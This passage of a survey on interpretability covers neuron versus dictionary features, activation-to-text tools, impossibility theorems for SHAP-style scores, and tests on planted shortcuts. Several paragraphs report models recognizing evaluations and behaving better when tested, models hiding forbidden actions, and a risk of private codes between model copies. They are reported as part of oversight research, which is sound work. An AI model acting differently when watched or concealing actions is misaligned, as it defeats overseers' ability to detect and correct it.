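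Graphs leave out some of the computation by design. They include the information that attention moved between positions but not why it moved. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show the most important step, how the model had picked out 1945. Graphs also omit inactive features, although suppressing a feature can be the decisive step. For example, one group of features makes the model decline to answer, and the model answers questions about well-known people partly because other features suppress this group.

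Unusual inputs cause a different problem. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

The replacement may also produce the right activations through a different mechanism from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the corrected replacement and made the matching change in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They therefore treat graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model.

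### The case for dictionaries, and the case for neurons

If neurons themselves were readable, researchers could avoid the replacement and its errors. Direct comparisons, as well as the toy model, provide evidence against this. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder features with the model's own neurons, after setting weak neuron activations to zero. The features did substantially better on every measure, including automated scores for how well a text description fits. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, principal components (directions that capture the most variation across all the neurons) gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. *NeuronScope* (2026) also treats many neurons in language models as polysemantic, and uses several AI agents to separate each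 neuron's different meanings.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata now thinks some of the evidence they helped produce is mistaken, including a 2023 OpenAI project's finding that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

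The essay, published in October 2026, counts the cat-and-car neuron among the classic examples that researchers misread. It also reinterprets a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination.

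Cammarata calls the alternative explanation recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron starts to detect patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

Cammarata tested this on InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easily interpretable, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. If superposition were at work, the small versions should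 have packed unrelated concepts together.

This is the best evidence in the essay because it tests a case where the two explanations predict different things. It may not fully apply to language models. A network with too few neurons can merge kinds of car with little loss, but it can't merge facts about two unrelated people with so little loss.

For language models, the main evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits examine neuron poles, where a pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

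### What the 90 per cent depends on

Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how weak an activation must be before it stops counting, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If only strong activations count, the share of poles without arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%, but the samples are small. The 90% figure is therefore only a rough guide, as Cammarata warns. Related responses also matter when monitoring a model, because a neuron labelled "Titanic" that activates on steam engines will raise false alarms.

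*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, relies less on judging what belongs together. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which a judge model used to tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

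The 95% is less impressive than the 73%, because random text is usually easy to rule out. A description as broad as "sport" would do well on a basketball neuron, but predicting the activations token by token requires a more exact description.

inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far these results go in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeated the loss test on 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, no one could read 286,000 of them for each token. The study hasn't yet tested the claim that 90% of the neurons have one main job.

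testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects to the choice of texts. People want to understand models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may not be easy to describe where it matters.

### Measuring what a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide separate evidence from work at Anthropic. They studied what a neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier researchers mostly studied which inputs activate it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap used a tool to translate these vectors into words, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

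One neuron in a Llama model promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though the inputs have little in common. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

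So a neuron can look polysemantic by its inputs and have a single meaning by its output. Much of the dispute comes from such differences in what researchers measure:

| Source | What it counts as interpretable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Automated scores for how well text descriptions fit | Transcoder features beat neurons |
| Cammarata | One main job per neuron pole | Roughly 90% of poles |
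| Tigges and colleagues | Activations that a description can predict | 73% of repairable damage recovered |
| Shone and Dunlap | No two unrelated concepts added at once | About 99% of cases or more |

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a circuit's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Their method lets researchers trace circuits through the original neurons. Three groups using different tests have now found neurons more useful than the work of 2023 suggested, though none has shown that dictionaries are unnecessary.

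Superposition would remain even if every neuron represented only one feature. A language model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors that neurons add to the stream must overlap. Ameisen and colleagues found this overlap with their transcoder features. Many pairs of features had large weights between them but were never active together, so those connections didn't affect what the model did.

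### Translating activations into text

Other tools describe a whole activation vector in words, without choosing a unit of analysis such as the neuron or the feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the language model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation vector, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training improves both copies by rewarding accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector.

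That reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true. A description could include invented details as long as the rest let the second model reconstruct the vector, and in principle the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly encourage faithful explanations, so they check the output in other ways. One check tested whether the descriptions reveal facts that can be inferred from the context, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested.

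They also used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested without saying so. The research roundup *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that on 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the descriptions mentioned being tested, compared with 4% on ordinary conversations, an estimate of the false-alarm rate. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. The rate also changed in the expected direction when researchers made the tests more realistic or directly adjusted the activations linked to this awareness. The adjustments are better evidence than the comparison with 4%, since a rate just above 5% could be mostly false alarms.

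In the same audit, the descriptions helped the researchers trace why the model sometimes answered in Russian unprompted. The cause was malformed training data, which they could inspect for themselves.

Shone and Dunlap used a simpler tool, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how small changes in the activations at one layer affect later ones. Averaging these tables over many token positions gives each layer a fixed linear map that turns its activations into a list of likely words.

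Some positions have very noisy gradients that spoil the average. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate map for each group, gives little weight to groups with poor results, and filters out spurious words. In the researchers' tests, it was more reliable than the original at revealing intermediate results that the model used in its reasoning.

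Like probes, both tools can find information that a model doesn't use. In the neuron dispute, the J-lens may also miss a role that no obvious word describes, because it shows what a vector would lead the model to output.

### A full account or a useful tool

For years, much of this work aimed to explain everything a network computes, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from that goal in 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should work directly on safety problems where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress by results on tasks.

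*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates this with an audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognizing them as tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They got this result without a full account of how the model recognized tests.

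Anthropic's team has since also moved from its long-term programme of breaking networks into interpretable parts to work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is less useful for catching problems. Another is that models have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to such behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

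Cammarata, by contrast, suggests that researchers may have struggled in the past few years because they were studying imperfect replacements for the network. If so, returning to the network's own neurons could revive the search for a full account of it. Agents could run the experiments, which would reduce the human labour that limits attribution graphs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on practical tasks, as DeepMind's team recommends. Neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. A classifier is usually better for someone who only needs a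 detector and has labelled examples, but it finds only what its labels describe, and auditors often don't know in advance what they are looking for.

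## Theorems on what feature scores cannot show

Several groups have proved that a feature score, even when computed exactly, can give the wrong answer to the practical questions people usually use it for. A positive score for income does not guarantee that earning more would help, and a score of zero does not guarantee that income made no difference. The theorems rest on different assumptions, which largely determine how much each one matters to someone with an ordinary model.

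### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study scores with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover observational SHAP, which breaks linearity because it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

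The user in this theorem sees the scores for one input and wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if a particular feature increased slightly. They may use any rule they like to turn the scores into an answer, including one that involves chance. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test and grade the rule on the hardest model of each kind. Specificity is its lowest success rate on models whose output rises, and sensitivity is its lowest success rate on models whose output falls. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and always answering "rises" gets 1 and 0. Under the theorem's assumptions, no rule based on complete and linear scores can do better than such guesses:

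$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

For a model with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at 2 minus its output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Output just above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Rises |
| $2-\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Falls |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Stays the same |
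| $6-6x$ up to 1, then $x-1$ | 6 | 1 | −5 | Rises |

The first three models have the same score, but each behaves differently. The last has a large negative score, although increasing the feature increases the output. The general proof uses the same method, keeping the model unchanged near the input and altering it further away until the score takes the required value. Adding more features doesn't help the user, because the model's output may not depend on them, and linearity then reduces the problem to one feature again.

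The proof needs a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and a class of models flexible enough to change slope there. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere, but it still applies to models whose steepness is limited. Tree ensembles produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but the same method works on them because changing the leaf values for distant inputs changes the score without changing nearby outputs. The plain gradient does not depend on the baseline and correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes, though it can be wrong for larger ones.

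Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. They warn against this kind of inference. A criterion is either applied or not, so a theorem about continuous features doesn't strictly cover this case. But the inference also fails in the two-input model from earlier sections, where A has a SHAP score of zero at A = 1, B = 1, yet switching A to 0 moves the output from 1 to 1.5. The study's conclusion may still be true, but the scores alone don't establish it.

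### Beyond the hardest case

A rule that worked on every network except one contrived example would still fail this test, so the theorem gives little information about typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove a result about averages. They take the one-feature models $ax^n - x$, draw $a$ from a normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models.

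They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three contained small images. They tested the feature scores on two tasks. The first was to tell whether the output would be higher after increasing a feature or after decreasing it, and the second was to identify features that moved the output unusually far. To find the right answers for 20 test cases per dataset, they made copies of each case with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on the copies.

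SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result matters less in practice, because each test concerned a single pixel and people read heatmaps by region. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, although both tasks suit methods that measure only the effect of small changes. SHAP compares the input with cases that may be very different from it. For example, an insurer's model might set a much higher price for an 80-year-old than for the average customer, but the same price for an 81-year-old. Age would then correctly receive a high SHAP score, but the score would be useless for predicting the effect of being a year older.

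Somebody who wants to know that effect can change the age and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such direct queries work if the output can't change faster than some rate $L$. Suppose a feature can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. A test with $n$ random queries then detects this with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

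and never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially when several features change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, a similar chance takes roughly 20,000 queries. The experiments didn't enter direct queries as a competing method, but they relied on such queries for the right answers.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove a related result in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2023). Here "robust" means that a small change in the input changes the scores only slightly. Suppose a benefits model accepts people who work under 10 hours a week or over 30. The smallest change that would get someone accepted is to work less if they work 19 hours, and to work more if they work 21. The score for hours must change sign between these two points to give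 each person the right direction. A robust score can change sign only by passing through zero, where it indicates no change for a person who still needs one. This conflict arises only near points where the best direction switches, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues can apply at any input.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

These results concern what would happen after a change. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) argue in *Explainability is Not a Game* that SHAP scores can also misrepresent which features matter to the current prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the two-input model at A = 1, B = 1, A is a sufficient set by itself, so A is relevant and B is irrelevant. Yet A's SHAP score is 0 and B's is 0.25.

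That model is the $\alpha = 0.25$ case of a family described in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025). The output is 1 whenever A is 1. When A is 0, the output is $1 + 2\alpha$ if B is 1 and $1 - 6\alpha$ if B is 0. For every nonzero $\alpha$, A alone guarantees the output but scores 0, while B is irrelevant but scores $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, B would score 100.

Marques-Silva and Huang also give a less abstract example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. Two versions of the model both predict 1 for every honours student and 0 for students who are neither on the honours programme nor studying arts. They differ only in what they predict for arts students who are not on the honours programme. The prediction to be explained is for an honours student from an urban household who studies science.

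| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for other arts students, urban | 7 | 3 |
| Prediction for other arts students, not urban | 4 | 2 |
| Score for being an honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Score for an urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Score for studying science | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In both versions, her honours status alone determines the prediction. It gets no credit in the first version and the most credit in the second, because the predictions changed for students who differ from her in both programme and subject.

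In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva defines one fault as an irrelevant feature scoring higher, ignoring sign, than a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant yes/no function of four yes/no features and found this fault in more than 55% of them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the fault can occur with any number of features. None of the four-feature functions showed the complete reversal in the college example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one has a nonzero score.

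Published models are better evidence than a count over all possible functions, which gives equal weight to functions that nobody would ever train. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined a medical decision tree with nine features, including neck stiffness, vomiting and seizures. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible combinations of symptoms, or about a fifth, though the share among actual patients may differ.

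### Scores built on sufficient sets

Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute these results to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement value function that assigns a set of features 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. This resembles an index of voting power that Shapley and Shubik published in 1954, in which a coalition of voters either wins or loses. If the features are revealed one at a time, a feature's corrected score is the share of all possible orders in which revealing that feature completes a guarantee.

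In the two-input model, A gets 1 and B gets 0. The result is less extreme for the lender that accepts anyone with a high income and either low debts or a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, income is the feature that completes the guarantee of acceptance in four of the six orders, and debts and the guarantor do so in one each. The corrected scores are therefore 0.67 for income and 0.17 for each of the others. If all combinations are equally likely, the ordinary SHAP scores are 0.46, 0.08 and 0.08, which rank the features the same way.

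A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and it doesn't depend on which numbers stand for the classes. But the scores always add up to 1, so they no longer account for the size of the output. They are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against an applicant.

For models with numerical outputs, the user also has to decide how far apart two outputs must be to count as different. In the two-input model, a tolerance of 0.6 makes the outputs 1 and 1.5 count as the same. Either A = 1 or B = 1 then guarantees the prediction, and the corrected scores become 0.5 each. B was irrelevant before and is now as important as A, although the model has not changed.

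Exact corrected scores also take a lot of computation. A program called nuSHAP estimates them by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it checks each guarantee only against a sample of cases. This is fast, but if no two people in the sample have exactly the same income, income will pass as a sufficient set because the sample contains no counterexample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets. They scored the overlap between the two feature rankings from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on the Iris flowers, about 0.4 on spam and close to 0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, which is too strong given how much the overlap varied across datasets. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better, because the two programs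 estimate different quantities.

### Departure from an average

The best defence of SHAP starts from that difference. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) explains that a Shapley value mainly measures how far a feature shifted the prediction from the average. On that reading, the scores in the two-input model are correct, and A scores zero because its upward and downward shifts cancel.

The defence also explains the college example. The student's prediction is 1 in both versions, but the average prediction is 1.42 in the first and 0.92 in the second. Her prediction therefore goes from below average to above average, so an explanation of how it differs from the average has to change.

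Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it breaks the rule that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. A defender of SHAP can accept all their calculations but reject that rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They cite the critique among many examples of people drawing wrong conclusions from explanations, and want whoever supplies an explanation to state what it means.

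The critics reply that users didn't invent the wrong reading. Marques-Silva and Huang point out that earlier work on Shapley explanations described a value of 0 as indicating no contribution. They have a point, since people are likely to treat a zero as unimportance when software labels its output "feature importance". Both sides accept the calculations but disagree over whether the people who receive these scores want to know about a departure from an average, and over how much published work depends on reading the scores as importance. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP. In a July talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) went further and called rigorous explanation with SHAP or LIME a myth.

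Reassessing every study that used SHAP seems excessive. The critique is a problem for studies that discarded a feature because it scored zero, and researchers can check those by changing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. It has little bearing on studies that used SHAP to find which risk factors push predictions away from the average.

### When retraining reverses the ranking

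The results so far concern one fixed model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider retraining the model on the same data with a different random seed. They want a ranking of features to be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking has no ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of scores in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

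Suppose income has a higher feature score than debt in a model from one training run, but a lower score in a model from another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a faithful ranking of the second model would put debt first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The proof checker Lean has verified a version of this proof.

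Collinearity (strong correlation between features) matters here only as a reason to expect such reversals. When two features carry almost the same information, training can rely on either. Caraker and colleagues argue that reversals are certain if the two features are interchangeable in both the data and the training procedure, though their argument that the scores won't tie exactly is informal. Strongly correlated features need not be interchangeable, and if one predicts the outcome clearly better, it may rank first in every run.

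They also estimate how lopsided the scores become. In a boosted ensemble, the feature that the first tree happens to choose removes much of the error that the other feature could have explained. For two features with correlation $\rho$ and an ensemble with $T$ trees, they assume that the first feature gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. They also assume that scores are proportional to split counts. The ratio of the scores is then

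$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The checker can confirm that this formula follows from the assumptions, but not that real boosting satisfies them. The researchers' measurements with the boosting library XGBoost suggest that it often doesn't:

| Ratio of split counts | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
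| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

A correction for how much signal each split captures fits the shallowest trees much better. Caraker and colleagues describe their bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, but at high correlations even that description overstates their accuracy.

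A random forest trains its trees independently, so neither feature gets a lasting advantage. By an informal argument, the ratio of their scores is $1 + O(1/\sqrt{T})$, which approaches 1 as the number of trees $T$ grows. Two interchangeable features can still swap ranks in a very large forest, but a reader can see from the scores that the difference is tiny.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They consider this a lower bound because their test would have missed many cases. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how often two given features swap ranks. On artificial data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, correlated pairs swapped ranks between 16% and 19% of the time. Caraker and colleagues describe the ranking of a collinear pair as a coin flip, but only fully interchangeable features should swap 50% of the time.

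### Averaging over models, and what the average describes

Their remedy, called DASH, is to train many models and average the size of each feature's SHAP scores across them. Features that are interchangeable end up with similar averages, and a statistical test can then report them as tied. With 25 models, the rate of swaps on the artificial data fell to between 3% and 4%. The number of models needed for a swap rate of at most 5% is about

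$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two features' scores and $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies from run to run. For the least stable pair in a set of breast cancer data, the formula gives about 120 models.

If one model relies on income and another on debt, their scores should differ, so the theorem does not imply that the explanations are at fault. Caraker and colleagues say that it is no criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes Shapley values for each model. An explanation would be at fault if the scores changed while the model's behaviour stayed the same, as happened with path-dependent TreeSHAP when two trees computed the same function.

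To tell these cases apart, a lender could run both models on applicants with high incomes and high debts, or low incomes and low debts. The correlation makes such applicants rare, but the two models should disagree on them. If the decisions differ, the unstable ranking shows that an applicant's result, and not only its explanation, depends on a random seed. Averaging the explanations would hide this.

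Caraker and colleagues also object that the reasons American lenders must give refused applicants could change with the seed. But those reasons should describe the model that made the decision. DASH leaves that model unchanged and describes what models trained this way tend to rely on, so a lender using it could tell an applicant that income and debt mattered equally when the lender's model used only one of them. DASH's average suits a researcher who wants to know which features are generally useful for prediction.

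In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) define SHAP scores for the true average outcome at each combination of features, rather than for a chosen model's predictions. No one can observe that average, but it doesn't change with the random seed. Their method estimates a feature's overall importance from data and gives a confidence interval. It assumes that combining some features of one person with the remaining features of another gives a person who could exist, and that such people aren't too rare. This is less plausible when features are strongly collinear. The intervals also describe the population, not the particular model that refused somebody.

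### From possible failures to ordinary use

One counterexample refutes a rule such as "a score of zero means that the feature has no effect", and better software can't make the rule true. How often the rule fails depends on the models that people train. A bank whose model is nearly linear may never see a serious failure, but it can't learn whether it is in that position from a theorem about all ReLU networks or from the scores. Günther and colleagues cite their earlier proof that scores for single predictions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and note that a user can't tell from an explanation whether the model is simple enough.

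They propose attaching this information to the explanation. Their sample card is for a decision tree, trained on German credit data, that refuses an applicant with no savings. The usual explanation would only be advice to save 100 Deutschmarks. On the card, they add that saving more is fine, that housing and other loans make no difference, and that the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. They also warn that a change of job might alter the decision. Without the card, an applicant could follow the advice, open a checking account along with the savings account, and be refused again.

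Each statement on the card holds for one model over a stated range of inputs, so the impossibility theorems don't rule it out. The bank can read the range off the branches of a small tree but has to search for one in a larger model. Günther and colleagues also design a card that shows how much SHAP scores vary for similar patients, but they find that the scores can be tied to the prediction only when the model has no strong interactions between features.

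## Tests on models and data whose workings are known

Theorems show that feature scores can fail, but to measure how often they do, researchers need to know the right explanation in advance. They do this by generating data from a formula, planting a mark that a network must rely on, scrambling a network's weights, or training a language model to conceal specific information. Both what researchers know in advance and what they can conclude from a failed test depend on the design.

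### Data from a known formula

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network. Then they ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They ran the simulation 500 times.

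When the features were independent, the rankings of the top ten were close to the true order, with rank correlations near 1. Adding correlations between features, mostly weak ones (the median absolute correlation was about 0.2), typically lowered the median rank correlation to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, a feature from the true top three dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

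These figures compare the explanations with the formula behind the data, not with the fitted models. Suppose the risk of a loan depends only on its size, but monthly repayments rise and fall with size. A random forest might split on both features. A faithful explanation of that forest would credit both, and this test would count the credit given to repayments as an error. Some of the disagreement may come from models that learned something other than the formula. The linear regression could help separate errors in the model from errors in the explanation, because its fitted weights can be read directly and compared with the rankings.

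Cickovic and Serafino's design does not support their claim that the methods can obscure the true drivers of a model's behaviour. Their simulation does support a warning to analysts who use feature rankings to learn what drives defaults. Caraker and colleagues' theorem on correlated features gives a related reason for caution, because retraining can reverse such a ranking. Cickovic and Serafino suggest scoring related features as a group and examining how a model's output changes when its inputs change.

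### Marks that a network must use

To test whether an explanation reflects the model, researchers need to know what the model relies on. They can't establish this just by planting a shortcut in the training data. If every X-ray from a cancer centre has a timestamp, a network may use the timestamp, the tumour or both.

To limit what a network could learn from the original images, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, kept each image's label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. They then added a mark to every image whose new label was positive. With $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original photograph can predict the new label, so a network that gets 95% of new images right must be using the mark.

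In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species in images with added marks. The marks were a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue, each confined to a known region. For the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, a good method should have placed nearly all of its scores inside that region. The regions covered 40% of the image, so scores spread evenly would have put 40% there. SHAP did best, but it placed only 69% there on average. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

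The target of nearly 100% is slightly too strict because the rest of the photograph can still push the network's output up or down a little, even though high accuracy limits how often it changes the decision. Such small effects hardly justify putting almost a third of a method's scores in the wrong place. The methods also detected a watermark more often when it was present than when it was missing, although its absence was the reason for a negative prediction.

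The same method works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. Jain and Wallace's dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter had left open how often a heavily weighted word drives the output. In this test, the attention weights barely distinguished the words that drove the output from the rest. However, because the network was recurrent, attention to neighbouring words may also have carried information about the articles.

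### Highlighted, but not used

A method can also fail by highlighting a mark that the network ignores. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one test, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a network to estimate age group. They then added the tag to other images to check directly whether the network relied on it. They classed a network as using the tag if more than 85% of those images switched to the pre-puberty class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

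They then used four methods to explain the outputs of both kinds of network on tagged images, and measured how closely each map resembled one that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated maps score close to 0. One of the methods, guided backpropagation, is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU.

| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
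|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the tag better when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the tag. This is why DeGrave and colleagues needed to swap the laterality markers in their chest X-rays after the saliency maps had highlighted them.

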